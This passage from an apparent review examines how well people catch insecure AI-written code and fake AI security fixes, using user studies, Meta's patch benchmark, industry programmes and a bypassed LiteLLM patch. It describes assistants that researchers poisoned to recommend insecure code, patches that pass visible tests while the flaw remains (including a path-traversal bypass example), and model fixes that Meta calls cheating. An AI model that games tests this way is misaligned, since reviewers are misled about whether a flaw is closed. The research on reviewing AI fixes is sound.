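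The 22% advantage also depends on the choice of measure. The assisted students wrote more code, which lowers the number of bugs per line even if the total is the same. They averaged 2.21 severe bugs per function that compiled, against 2.09 for the others. This gap of about 6% doesn't show that the assistant did harm, because the two groups finished different mixes of functions, but it does make the 22% advantage less impressive. Only 58 of the 105 students who signed up handed in code, and the more persistent students may have differed in other ways.

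#### Where the bugs came from

The researchers logged every suggestion and traced each of the 564 bugs in the assisted students' code to its source. Students wrote 63% of the bugs themselves, and 36% came from suggestions, either unchanged or edited. Since students wrote about 60% of the code, their own lines were about as buggy as the assistant's.

They looked at one bug in more detail. It occurs when a function that receives an item's name carelessly stores the pointer instead of copying the text. If the program later frees that text, the list is left with a dangling pointer, resulting in a use-after-free. Of the 29 assisted students, 24 handed in code with this bug. For 17 of them, the bug appeared in a suggestion before it appeared in their file.

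These 24 students received 230 suggestions containing the bug and accepted 53 of them. They rejected more than three quarters but still ended up with the flaw, since accepting one was enough. One student received 69 suggestions containing the bug and accepted five. The rejections don't show that the students noticed the bug, because people also reject suggestions when they are in the middle of typing something else.

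Five programs that the same model wrote without human help had about 2.0 severe bugs per function that compiled, close to the rate for both groups of students. The sample is small, but there is no evidence in it that the students were filtering out the model's memory errors.

### Two problems with Copilot

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, tested GitHub Copilot on 25 people, 23 of them students. Each person solved two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without, and had an hour for each. The easier problem was to write a sign-in function, and the harder one was to write code that carried out a series of transactions listed in a file. The researchers told everyone to write secure code.

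One of the researchers and a doctoral student checked each solution for a fixed list of weaknesses, 11 for the sign-in problem and 12 for the transactions one. A solution's score was the percentage of those weaknesses it avoided. They counted only working solutions.

| | With Copilot, median (average) | Without Copilot, median (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (20 working solutions) | 81.8 (77.3) | 81.8 (80.9) |
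| Transactions (18 working solutions) | 54.2 (56.7) | 41.7 (50.0) |

On the harder problem, solutions written with Copilot avoided, on average, less than one more of the 12 weaknesses than those written without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with about nine people in each group, only a very large difference would have been. Asare and colleagues suggest that people under pressure stop caring about security and settle for anything that works, whereas Copilot writes code of the same quality however hard the problem is, but they say they could not test this.

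The participants accepted 84% of Copilot's suggestions and edited only about a fifth of the ones they accepted. They edited slightly fewer on the harder problem.

The researchers chose not to screen participants for security experience because they wanted to study ordinary developers, and they suggested its effect as a topic for later work. Their data therefore don't show whether security-aware participants would have been more selective.

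### Why the results in C look better

Asare and colleagues think their results conflict with those of Perry and colleagues mainly because the two groups tested different tools. That probably explains some of the conflict, but Perry's C task also gave a mixed result, with the same tool and the same people who had done badly in Python and JavaScript. The assistant often answered the C task in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly, so it had less opportunity to do harm.

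A more basic difference between the tasks is how many decisions affected security. In Perry's study, an answer's security usually depended on one decision, such as which cipher to use or whether to join strings into a database command, so one bad suggestion there made the whole answer insecure. The shopping list task involved many small decisions about pointers. Even without help, students made about two severe mistakes per function, so a mediocre assistant doesn't stand out.

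Perry and colleagues graded whether each person had solved a security problem, while Sandoval and colleagues counted weaknesses. The most common weakness was using a pointer without checking that it was valid, which may matter little in a program that never passes in an invalid one. Averaging over hundreds of such bugs can hide a small number of serious ones.

The students at New York University could also return to their code over two weeks, while Perry's participants had two hours for everything. All three studies relied mainly on students, and none had enough people with a security background to study them separately with any precision.

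### An assistant altered to recommend MD5

When an assistant gives mostly reasonable advice, it is difficult to tell whether people notice the bad parts. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password storage task and divided them into four conditions. In three of the conditions, developers had a copy of ChatGPT that the researchers had altered to suggest MD5, which is insecure for storing passwords.

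The researchers tried three kinds of help: a prompt to think about security, a warning that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and published guidelines on storing passwords. All three made developers more aware of security. Even so, 32% of those who were warned accepted a weak suggestion, and often said they were confident in it.

About two thirds of the people who got a warning did not accept the weak code, so the result is less bleak than it may sound. The 32% acceptance rate is also imprecise. If the four conditions were equal in size, it represents six of 19 people, and the true rate could be from about 15% to 54%.

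With the warning, developers no longer had to notice the problem themselves, so those who went ahead anyway either did not believe the warning or did not know what to use instead. More security knowledge would plausibly help with both, but the experiment varied the help people received, not their prior knowledge. Some code reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment also overlooked MD5, even when asked to look for security issues.

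Insecure suggestions can mislead professional developers too. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh and colleagues, 2023), 30 professional developers completed three programming tasks, some of them with an assistant that researchers had poisoned to suggest insecure code. Those with a poisoned assistant were more likely to write insecure code. Oh and colleagues concluded that developers need better security education and coding practices, but they did not test whether education reduces the risk.

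### Newer assistants

The most informative recent experiment is *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. Its 159 participants, hired through a freelancing site, built part of a Python web application that let users register, log in and manage a list of links. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security.

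Two researchers independently read each program and gave it one point for each of five security requirements it met. Programs written without AI averaged 1.81 points, those written with free Gemini 2.07, and those written with paid Gemini 2.26. These differences were not statistically significant, but more experienced programmers tended to write safer code.

Security experience did not. The table gives the average scores of the 138 people whose programs worked, with the number of people in brackets.

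| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 (20) | 2.12 (17) | 2.68 (19) |
| Some security experience | 1.81 (27) | 2.04 (24) | 2.00 (31) |

Without AI, participants with and without security experience performed almost identically. With paid Gemini, those without experience did better. This could be chance, since the groups are small and the researchers did not design the experiment to test this combination. They suggest that people without experience may have relied on Gemini more heavily or asked it more pointed questions about security. One participant without experience said they trusted the code because they knew too little to tell whether it was insecure.

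If the pattern is real, it suggests that scepticism does not always make programmers safer, because rejecting suggestions from an assistant that knows more than they do can make the code worse. Several participants with relevant experience said that they had checked Gemini's output and could spot weak points, but their group's scores did not reflect that confidence.

The group with security experience was also broad. It included anyone who had taken a security course, built security features or worked on security in their spare time. Only 10 of the 159 participants had worked at a company related to IT security, too few to show whether specialists do better.

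Gemini helped most with well-known problems. Insecure password storage fell from 40% of programs without AI to 17% with the free version and 20% with the paid one, and SQL injection fell from 21% to 7% and 14%, respectively. But well over 90% of programs in every group lacked protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send unintended requests. Most programs also failed to check their input properly. Human reviewers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues similarly did better on well-known flaws than on obscure ones, so reviewers and assistants will tend to overlook the same flaws.

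#### Asking for security still works

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, also studied password storage and let participants use whichever AI assistant they preferred. They ran a laboratory study with 21 computer science students and an online study with 80 freelance developers. In both, each participant received an instruction to store the passwords securely, an instruction to use AI, both, or neither.

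Many people used an AI assistant without being told to, and they often neglected security unless the task asked for it. Among the freelancers, the security instruction significantly improved the code, and also telling them to use AI did not weaken the effect. People who used AI while paying attention to security scored higher than those who did not use AI.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, before AI assistants were common, found that none of its student participants stored passwords securely unless asked to. The assistants have not changed this much, because people still have to want the good advice that is available.

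Participants also said they doubted the assistants' answers on security, citing outdated information and possible vulnerabilities, yet they often copied the code. A reviewer's stated scepticism is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they check.

In another experiment, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), freelance developers wrote Java code with and without Copilot, using existing components for encrypted connections and for logging in through another service. On the login task, more people produced working code with Copilot than without it. The researchers caution that some participants may already have known the components, which makes it hard to separate the tool's contribution from the person's.

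### From accepting a suggestion to reviewing a fix

As Biolo and colleagues point out, experiments on people using AI assistants have mostly concerned new code, and studies of repair have observed developers without a controlled comparison. Programmers in the new-code experiments are building a feature. No one has pointed them to a flaw, and they have no proof of concept to run. A reviewer of a security fix usually has both, so the failure rates from these experiments are likely too high for the part of a review that concerns the reported flaw.

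Reviewers looking for other exploit paths and newly added flaws are in a position more like that of the programmers. One participant in Perry's study, who had been programming for 44 years, received signing code that would not run because it lacked an import. They worked out the problem, wrote tests to confirm that the signatures were correct, and submitted the code once the tests passed, but it still contained an insecure choice of randomness. A reviewer who approves a patch after replaying the proof of concept and seeing the attack fail has likewise stopped before checking for other flaws.

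A programmer who doubts a suggestion can ignore it and write the function another way, so secure code may reflect skill at writing code rather than skill at judging suggestions. This seriously weakens finished code as evidence that programmers can detect insecure suggestions. In the Gemini experiment, programming experience could have improved the scores without helping anyone notice a bad suggestion.

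A better test would grade every suggestion as secure or insecure, log whether the person accepted it, and compare people with different amounts of security knowledge. Researchers could then count misses and false alarms, as in a study of patches. Sandoval and colleagues had logs of accepted and rejected suggestions but no measure of security knowledge.

Even then, the scale would differ. Each suggestion in their study was at most 64 tokens long, roughly 250 characters, and the student had just written the code around it. An agent's patch arrives finished, may touch several files, and often changes a program the reviewer did not write. A careful reader can check a few lines as they appear, but may skim a long diff that has already passed its tests.

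The flaws may also be harder to recognise. Someone who knows that MD5 is weak can reject it wherever they see the name, but the length check that guards only `signup()` has no such cue.

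## Do people who repair code with AI notice that the flaw remains?

They sometimes do, but the evidence comes from a few small studies. Professional developers have rejected some AI fixes because the flaw was still there, and people with security experience have recognized a misleading AI report that novices did not question. In another study, participants said they trusted the AI's output with little checking, yet every AI-assisted fix that kept the program working also passed hidden security tests. These participants started from code with a known or suspected flaw, unlike the programmers who used an assistant to write new code.

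### Ghost tests and fake fixes

Biolo and colleagues studied fixes that look finished but are not. Each task uses a single Python file from an open-source project. Participants read a description of what the code should do, but must find the vulnerability themselves before repairing it.

Participants can run a set of visible tests as often as they like. Some check the program's features, and others try one particular exploit. When a participant submits a repair, the software also runs ghost tests, which try different exploits of the same flaw. Participants never see these tests or their results.

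In a hypothetical example, a program serves files from one folder, and an attacker can escape it by requesting `../secret.txt`. A participant makes the program delete every `../` from the request, and the visible exploit fails. A ghost test then requests `....//secret.txt`. Deleting the `../` in the middle leaves `../secret.txt`, and the attack works again.

Biolo and colleagues define a fake fix as a repair that passes the visible tests but leaves the root cause in place. Their scoring formula is slightly broader, since it includes any submission that passes the feature tests but fails any security test, even a visible one. Someone who gave up and submitted code while the visible exploit still worked would therefore be counted as producing a fake fix, though they could have seen that the flaw remained.

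The experiment has a crossover design, in which every participant repairs code both by hand and with AI. After two training tasks, one group repairs the first and third of four files by hand and the second and fourth with AI, and the other group does the reverse. A very skilled participant therefore improves the results for both conditions, and an easy file helps both equally. Comparing two separate groups would take many more people, because differences in skill could hide the effect of the AI.

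#### The pilot

The eight PhD students in the pilot each repaired four files, which produced 16 submissions by hand and 16 with AI.

| Outcome | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the feature tests | 9 (56%) | 8 (50%) |
| Passed all the security tests | 7 (44%) | 8 (50%) |
| Fake fixes | 2 (12%) | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 (31%) | 7 (44%) |

Biolo and colleagues predicted more fake fixes with AI, but both fake fixes in the pilot occurred in the manual condition. The pilot is far too small to test the prediction. Even if AI made no difference, both would occur in the manual condition about one time in four.

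The students said they knew little about the database systems and vulnerabilities involved, so they relied on the assistant and barely checked its output. This did no apparent harm, perhaps because the visible security tests caught the bad suggestions. Some students also noticed that changing a single line could make the visible tests pass, and they weren't sure whether their patches were correct.

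The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old at the time of the study. It could not take in a whole file at once, so the students had to choose which parts of the code to show it. A current coding agent would choose the code itself, so the person might understand the repair less well.

#### The planned main study

For the main study, Biolo and colleagues will extend the time limit from 20 to 30 minutes because 12 of the 32 pilot sessions ran out of time. Participants will choose among GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all small models with free access. No results seem to have appeared yet.

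With 60 people, each condition would have 120 submissions. By a rough calculation, that would usually be enough to detect a rise in the rate of fake fixes from the pilot's 12% to 24%, but usually not a rise to 18%.

The 60 freelance developers will each rate their own security experience from 1 to 5, but the researchers plan to split participants by experience only when they analyse opinions of the assistant. They consider a split unnecessary for the security results because each person is compared with themselves. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of AI, but it won't show whether people with more security experience submit fewer fake fixes. Anyone with the data could check this, though few of the freelancers are likely to be specialists.

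### Developers judging fixes to their own projects

In *Closing the Gap* (2024), Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues watched 17 developers at Microsoft use an AI tool on software they were developing. The tool flagged suspected vulnerabilities, explained them and proposed fixes written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Across 24 projects it produced 170 alerts and 50 fixes.

These developers knew more about security than most. They had a median of 11 years' experience and rated their own security consciousness at a median of 4 out of 5. More than half had expertise in building static analysis tools, which is closer to specialist knowledge than a course in secure programming is. But many such tools look for ordinary bugs, and the researchers did not ask whether any of the developers had found or exploited vulnerabilities for a living.

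The developers commented directly on 24 of the 50 fixes and judged that 75% of those had significant problems. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Developers' verdict | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Useful, without significant problems | 6 (25%) |
| Did not suit the project's code | 5 (21%) |
| Left the vulnerability in place | 5 (21%) |
| The tool inserted the code incorrectly | 4 (17%) |
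| Removed the flaw but broke a feature | 2 (8%) |
| Contained placeholder comments instead of a repair | 2 (8%) |

The developers rejected all 18 bad fixes, but only five because the flaw remained. Two others were placeholder comments that also repaired nothing, but recognizing that takes no security knowledge. The other 11 rejections concerned code quality or how well the fix suited the project.

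In one case, the tool warned that a web request to delete a chat room could carry a malicious database command, and it proposed code to clean the input. The developer agreed there was a problem but preferred to check that the room's ID was a number, as it always should be, or to reuse a cleaning routine the project already had. They thought either would be easier to understand and maintain. Checking for a number would also avoid the fragility of the Spring AI patches that escaped characters.

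Knowing the project also helped developers notice gaps that make a fix incomplete, such as changes needed elsewhere in the code. The tool could edit only one function at a time. One developer approved of the way a fix changed a function but said "I would have to go find all the places where it's used".

Another developer noticed that the AI's fix used `btoa`, a JavaScript function that only re-encodes text in a form anyone can reverse, even though the AI's explanation had warned against it. Comparing an explanation with the code takes little expertise, but it works only when the two disagree. A model that misunderstands a flaw will usually make the same mistake in both.

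#### What the rejections leave out

Nobody attacked the six fixes that the developers found useful, so the study gives no rate of misses.

The count of five may also be too low. Steenhoek and colleagues put each fix into one category, based on what the developer said about it. A developer who rejected a fix for ignoring the project's own library might not have noticed that the fix was also insecure. Such a rejection protects the program just as well, but it doesn't show whether the developer can spot a remaining flaw.

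The developers were also asked to judge the tool while thinking aloud, which probably made them more critical than they would be in their normal work. Many of the tool's alerts were false, and the developers considered only 18% of the 51 alerts they discussed useful. One alert warned that an attacker might redirect users to a malicious site, but the developer knew that the web addresses came from a database that only the company controlled. An outside specialist might have approved an unnecessary fix.

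The quality of the tool's fixes is now mostly of historical interest. When Steenhoek and colleagues tried it on 24 known Java vulnerabilities, it repaired three correctly, and its patches for 19 others were either wrongly inserted or did not compile. Today's agents compile and test their work, so reviewers will seldom see such mistakes. Fewer bad fixes will therefore be obvious, and reviewers will have to understand the flaw to catch a larger share of those that remain.

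### When the AI gets the flaw wrong

Security experience made some difference in *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, in which Mamede, Campos and colleagues asked 25 people to repair three C programs of about 100 lines. Each program used a pointer to memory that was no longer valid. Fourteen participants were novices in security, seven had some exposure to it, and four were experts who found and analysed vulnerabilities in industry or research.

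Each participant worked with three kinds of report, one per program. CodeQL, a static analysis tool, identified the flaw and its location but didn't suggest a fix. The researchers' own tool, SecGen, used GPT-4o to turn CodeQL's findings into a fuller explanation with a suggested fix. Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, gave generic advice and identified the wrong problem in two of the three programs.

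Nobody, including the experts, wrote a correct fix from an Amazon Q report. A correct fix had to remove the flaw, pass the researchers' tests and leave the functions' signatures unchanged, so some of the failed fixes may have removed the flaw but broken a test or changed a signature.

Everyone repaired the programs in the same order, so participants who received the Amazon Q report with the first program had no earlier report to compare it with. Among them, only those with some security background noticed that the report was wrong. Four novices noticed false Amazon Q reports, but only after seeing reports from the other two tools. This is the most direct sign in these studies that security knowledge helps people doubt an AI's account of a flaw, but it could easily be chance, because only about eight people can have received that report first.

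Noticing the mistake did not lead to a correct repair. Participants with more experience in vulnerability analysis were less likely to write a fix that removed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour (p < 0.05). Experience had no significant effect on how often they wrote an incorrect fix. With only 25 participants, the evidence for both findings is limited.

People can also fail to remove a bug even when they know for certain that it remains. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, gave 25 programmers nine programs with ordinary bugs, and ten of the programmers had GPT-4o mini to help. After each attempt, a program prover checked mathematically whether the code met its specification, so participants knew whether their fix had worked. The group with AI solved fewer tasks than the group without it. Some participants got stuck in what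 the researchers call a hallucination loop, trying one plausible but baseless suggestion after another.

Experienced programmers in that study did better without the AI, while novices did better with it. The experienced programmers sent about 5 prompts on average, compared with 25 for the novices, and used far less of the AI's output. This suggests that experienced people are more selective, but the evidence is weak because the AI group had only ten people. The prover would also have rejected a bad suggestion even if nobody had recognised it.

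### Adapting the designs to specialists

EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) summarises a crossover experiment on how AI affects experts and novices in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Twenty-four self-described experts and 24 novices each solved one challenge with a language model and one without. The novices understood the programs about twice as fast with AI, which brought them level with the experts. The experts did not speed up significantly.

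In about a fifth of the sessions, participants followed false leads from the AI, such as buffer overflows that did not exist. Experts often did so too, although they said they had little trust in the model's claims about vulnerabilities. Following a false lead is a different mistake from accepting an incomplete fix, but it suggests that specialists' scepticism may not protect them.

Biolo and colleagues could use the same structure, with specialists as a second group. As planned, the experiment can't distinguish participants who wrongly believe they fixed the vulnerability from those who know it remains but have run out of ideas. The researchers would also need to ask each participant, just before submission, whether the vulnerability was gone and how sure they were. A participant who said it was fixed, but whose code then failed the ghost tests, would have missed a remaining flaw.

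A study that waited for fake fixes to occur naturally would need many participants. If developers submitted fake fixes 12% of the time and specialists 6%, the researchers would need roughly 350 AI-assisted submissions from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which means 175 specialists at two submissions each. They would need far fewer participants if they started some tasks with a prepared AI fix, correct in some cases and fake in others, and asked participants to approve or repair it. Participants would also all judge the same fixes, instead of the different answers they get when they prompt the AI themselves.

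Steenhoek and colleagues' approach is better suited to comparing specialists with the developers who know the program. One of the project's developers and an outside specialist could judge each fix separately, and the researchers would then attack every fix that either accepted. They should also record all the reasons for a rejection, so that a complaint about style doesn't count as spotting a flaw. Writing exploits for private company code is expensive, so open-source projects with willing maintainers would be more practical.

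The main change to Mamede and colleagues' design would be to recruit far more than four experts. Some participants in each group should also read the misleading report first, because people who have just read two good reports have a standard for judging a bad one, and a reviewer at work may not.

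## What do human reviewers catch and miss in industrial AI patching?

Companies that produce AI security fixes say people review them, but they seldom publish how many fixes the reviewers rejected, and none seems to have published how many bad ones the reviewers missed. The clearest figure comes from a Meta research benchmark, where security experts rejected 39 of 44 AI fixes that had already survived fuzzing. Most other figures are the companies' own counts of flaws found, fixes submitted or fixes merged, and outsiders have checked very few of them.

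### Who reads a fix before it ships

In October 2025 Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent that repairs vulnerabilities in open-source software. According to SecurityWeek, it uses fuzzing, differential testing and logic solvers to look for the cause of a flaw. A language model then compares the original code with the patched code, and if the model finds that the patch has broken something, the agent revises it. The automated checks also cover the project's style guidelines (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) says its researchers review every patch before submitting it to the project's maintainers, who decide whether to accept it.

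CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes in about six months. DeepMind did not publish how many other patches its researchers had held back, or why.

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June 2026 to find and fix flaws in open-source projects such as the file-transfer tool cURL. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), people work alongside the AI from the start. Trail of Bits engineers reproduce each suspected flaw, compare it with the project's documentation and threat model (its account of which attacks it tries to prevent), remove duplicates and reassess the severity. They then develop a patch with the help of AI tools and submit it the way the maintainers prefer.

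The maintainers receive much more than a diff. In comments Trail of Bits published, they mention clear explanations, added tests and proofs of concept, which one maintainer found excellent for verification. But the engineer who vouches for a patch has usually helped produce it, so the maintainer may be the first person to review it independently.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software, the specialists mostly check findings rather than fixes. The model Claude Mythos Preview reports a suspected vulnerability, and Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces it, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the open-source maintainers then design the patch themselves, so the programme's open-source figures are weak evidence about AI-written fixes.

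Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code and proposes fixes. Within three weeks of its launch, customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic tells users in its documentation to review each proposed patch before applying it, according to Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes*, an opinion newsletter that calls the product Claude Code Security. Anthropic did not publish how many proposals customers rejected or rewrote, or whether the people who approved them were security specialists.

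| Programme | First people to check the AI's work | Who approves the fix | Published count of rejected fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender | DeepMind researchers | The project's maintainers | None |
| Patch the Planet | Trail of Bits engineers | The project's maintainers | None |
| Project Glasswing, open-source software | Anthropic or outside security firms, who check the finding | The project's maintainers, who also design the fix | None |
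| Claude Security | The customer's staff | The customer's staff | None |
| AutoPatchBench | Security experts working with Meta | Nobody, as it is a benchmark | 39 of 44 |

Careful review of this many fixes seems feasible. The experts who judged patches from the AI Cyber Challenge took about 42 minutes per flaw. At that pace, reviewing all 2,100 Claude Security fixes would take roughly 1,470 hours, or about 12 people working full time for the three weeks, spread across all the customers. A company's staff would probably need longer because they would lack those experts' advantages. 1Password warns that its cost figures leave out the work of confirming that a patch closes the vulnerability, which it calls nontrivial.

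### What experts rejected at Meta

Meta tested a simple patch generator on 113 bugs that fuzzing had found in C and C++ projects. These were the easier cases, because each bug's cause was in a single function. The generator gave a language model the crash report and the functions listed in it, and the model rewrote one of those functions. If the program did not build or still crashed, the model could try again.

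Meta then had security experts compare 44 patches written by its model Llama 4 Maverick with the developers' fixes. The 44 appear to be all the model's patches that had passed ten minutes of fuzzing.

| Stage | Patches left | Share of the 113 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Built and stopped the original crash | 73 | 65% |
| Passed ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 | 39% |
| Matched the developers' fix in differential testing | 12 | 11% |
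| Approved by security experts | 5 | 4% |

Differential testing rejected 32 of the 39 patches that the experts rejected, and it passed all five that they approved. The other seven bad patches passed every automated check, so without the experts, 7 of the 12 patches left at the end of the process would have been wrong.

Some of the seven may have passed because the comparison could not work. Meta's tool runs both programs and compares the values of their variables after the patched function returns. For a number of bugs, the crashing input never reached the point of comparison in the developers' version, so there was nothing to compare. If both versions took too long to finish, the tool counted them as equivalent.

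A reviewer of fixes for newly found flaws could not run this comparison and would receive all 44 patches. Only five were correct, so a reviewer who approved all five and caught 90% of the wrong patches would still approve about four wrong ones.

Meta's 89% rejection rate, published in 2025, is out of date as a measure of AI fixes. Meta's patch generator could not look beyond the crash report for the cause, and Team Atlanta found in 2026 that the best agents got about 20% of their test-passing patches wrong. Meta also does not say why the experts rejected each patch, so some of the 39 rejected patches may have closed the flaw but broken a feature. Nobody knows how many bad patches the experts missed, which is also true of the reviews of the AI Cyber Challenge patches.

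Meta describes some of the symptom fixes as cheating. They were more common when the researchers asked the model to retry in the same session. A reviewer who sees only the final diff cannot tell how many attempts came before it.

### Reviewers also correct the diagnosis

Companies publish more about how reviewers handle vulnerability reports than about how they handle fixes. In Project Glasswing, six outside firms, and Anthropic in a few cases, assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged that 165 (9.4%) were not real vulnerabilities and that another 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them. In total, the reviewers corrected the model on 38% of the findings.

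Trail of Bits engineers similarly found that models tend to rate every flaw as critical unless given explicit guidance. Giving the models the security documentation of pyca, a group of Python cryptography projects, sharply reduced false positives in those projects. One maintainer in Patch the Planet said that other AI-generated reports were usually right that a bug existed but almost always wrong about the project's security model. Much of what reviewers add at this stage is therefore knowledge of what the program is supposed to defend against.

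This should lead to better fixes, since wrong guidance about a flaw at least halved the rate of successful patches in 1Password's experiment. But none of the programmes has compared fixes based on reviewed reports with fixes based on unreviewed ones. Anthropic could make this comparison, because some maintainers asked it to send findings unassessed, and it had reported 1,129 bugs this way by May 2026.

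By then maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The count doesn't show how many reports maintainers rejected, because many of the bugs had been reported only recently and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches that projects released without an advisory.

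In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls it weird that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws and suspects that something is wrong with the data. His main complaint is that Anthropic withholds the details and asks the public to trust it. Anthropic says it withholds them to protect users until they have installed the patches. This is normal practice for undisclosed flaws, but it prevents outsiders from checking most of the totals yet.

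### What an acceptance rate shows

An acceptance rate is the share of proposed fixes that a program's maintainers agree to use. Readers can easily mistake it for the share that are correct, and published reports often omit the numbers needed to calculate it.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from the programme's first week. Maintainers had merged 37 of them, or 58%. The other 27 were not rejections, because the accompanying public list (Trail of Bits, 2026) classes pull requests only as merged or open.

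The programme's later tally has the same gap. It counts 679 patches written by engineers, of which maintainers had merged 472 and 207 were still open. Those two numbers add up to 679, so either maintainers had declined no patches or the tally leaves declined patches out. If it left out 50, for example, maintainers would have accepted 472 of the 522 patches they had decided on, or about 90%. The share of the 679 patches merged so far, 70%, mainly reflects how far maintainers had got through their queue.

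Many of the 64 first-week pull requests made changes other than vulnerability fixes, such as a clearer confirmation message for administrators of PyPI, the Python package index, and new features for a cryptography library. Trail of Bits also lists eight merged fixes that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote themselves within hours of receiving a private report. The company discloses both facts, but the merged total is much larger than the number of AI fixes that passed expert review.

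Fix rates are calculated per bug rather than per proposed patch, so they don't measure how often reviewers reject patches. Meta cites a Google report in which language models achieved a 15% fix rate on crashes found by fuzzing. If a tool fixes 150 of 1,000 bugs, reviewers might have accepted 150 of 160 proposed patches and rejected 6%, or accepted 150 of 600 and rejected 75%.

Even a properly calculated acceptance rate doesn't show whether reviewers rejected the right patches. Suppose two projects each receive 100 fixes, 20 of them wrong, and both accept 90%. The first project rejects 10 fixes because they leave the flaw open, so it ships 10 wrong fixes. The second rejects 10 because of their style or because they would be hard to maintain, and two of those happen to be wrong as well, so it ships 18 wrong fixes.

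Reviewers often reject fixes for reasons other than security, as did the Microsoft developers whom Steenhoek and colleagues observed. They can also rework a fix before accepting it. A maintainer praised Patch the Planet for patches that "only needed minor tweaks", but these are included in the total of merged patches along with those that needed no changes. A tweak might mean renaming a variable or correcting a faulty check.

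Reviewers can approve a dangerous change because it looks simple. On a security mailing list in April 2026, one developer asked people who publish vulnerabilities found with AI to at least have the AI write a possible patch too. May (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that simple, good-looking patches can hide serious security problems, citing a 2006 change to the OpenSSL package in Debian, a Linux distribution. A person made that change to silence warnings from a memory checker. It left OpenSSL with so little randomness that attackers could guess the keys it generated, and nobody noticed for well over a year.

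The submitter's reputation may also raise acceptance. Trail of Bits says that projects merged more than 375 of its engineers' pull requests in 2025, so many maintainers had reason to trust the company. That trust may be deserved, but the students in Papotti and colleagues' experiment moved towards patches from a tool labelled as security-focused even when the label was false. Nobody has tested whether maintainers would accept the same AI patch less often from a stranger.

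None of the programmes publishes a count of accepted fixes that later needed a second fix, which would be better evidence. The nearest figure is for ordinary code. Tech Trenches cites a Lightrun survey of 200 engineering leaders in which 43% of AI-generated changes needed manual debugging in production after passing their companies' tests. That figure relies on managers' answers to a survey by a company that sells debugging software, and it doesn't show how many of the problems affected security.

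### LiteLLM, a fix that shipped and failed

LiteLLM is a gateway that companies use to connect their software to AI models from different providers. It holds the passwords and keys for those providers' services so that it can pass requests on to them. It can also connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some of these tools run on the same machine as the gateway, so setting one up involves giving the gateway a command that starts the tool.

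LiteLLM let users test such a connection before saving it. The test feature accepted a complete configuration, including a command, and ran that command with the gateway's own privileges. According to Action1's *CVE-2026-42271*, anyone with a valid key to the gateway could use the feature, including an employee with very limited rights. Someone allowed only to send questions to an AI model could therefore run any program on the server. The flaw affected versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6.

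The update, version 1.83.7, restricted the test feature to administrators, according to Indusface's *CVE-2026-42271*. This is the standard fix for a missing permission check, and a reviewer reading the diff would probably recognise it as such. But the feature still starts a program from a command sent in a request, so the protection depends on every route to that operation passing through the new check and on the gateway always identifying administrators correctly.

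Researchers at the security company TrendAI reported a flaw in LiteLLM to its developers. When the researchers examined the update, they could still exploit the flaw, getting past the patch in less than a second, according to the Swedish trade site etn.se. The version history showed that the developers had used AI to write the patch. TrendAI thinks language models tend to choose common, well-documented fixes for a given type of flaw, which can stop one attack without removing the underlying problem.

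etn.se's account does not make clear how the bypass worked. If another route led to the same operation without the check, the fix was incomplete, like the length check that guarded only `signup()`. The check itself could also have been faulty.

Indusface describes another weakness, in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM uses. Starlette did not properly validate one web request header, and attackers could combine this with the LiteLLM flaw. Indusface tells users to update both, since updating only one leaves part of the attack open. A reviewer who read only the LiteLLM change would not have seen the Starlette problem. If TrendAI's bypass relied on that problem, the AI's patch was less at fault than etn.se's account suggests.

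Nobody seems to have said publicly who reviewed the patch at BerriAI, the company that develops LiteLLM, or whether anyone did. The version history shows that AI helped write the change, but a person may have rewritten part of it or approved it without reading it closely. The case therefore can't count as a miss by either a specialist or an ordinary developer.

This case does show specialists catching a bad AI fix, though only after its release. TrendAI's researchers had found the original flaw, so they knew what an attacker would try next. They were also looking for a way around the fix, which is a different aim from that of someone approving a change. A security company that examines an AI fix and finds nothing wrong has little reason to publish the result, so cases like this one can't show how often AI fixes fail after release.

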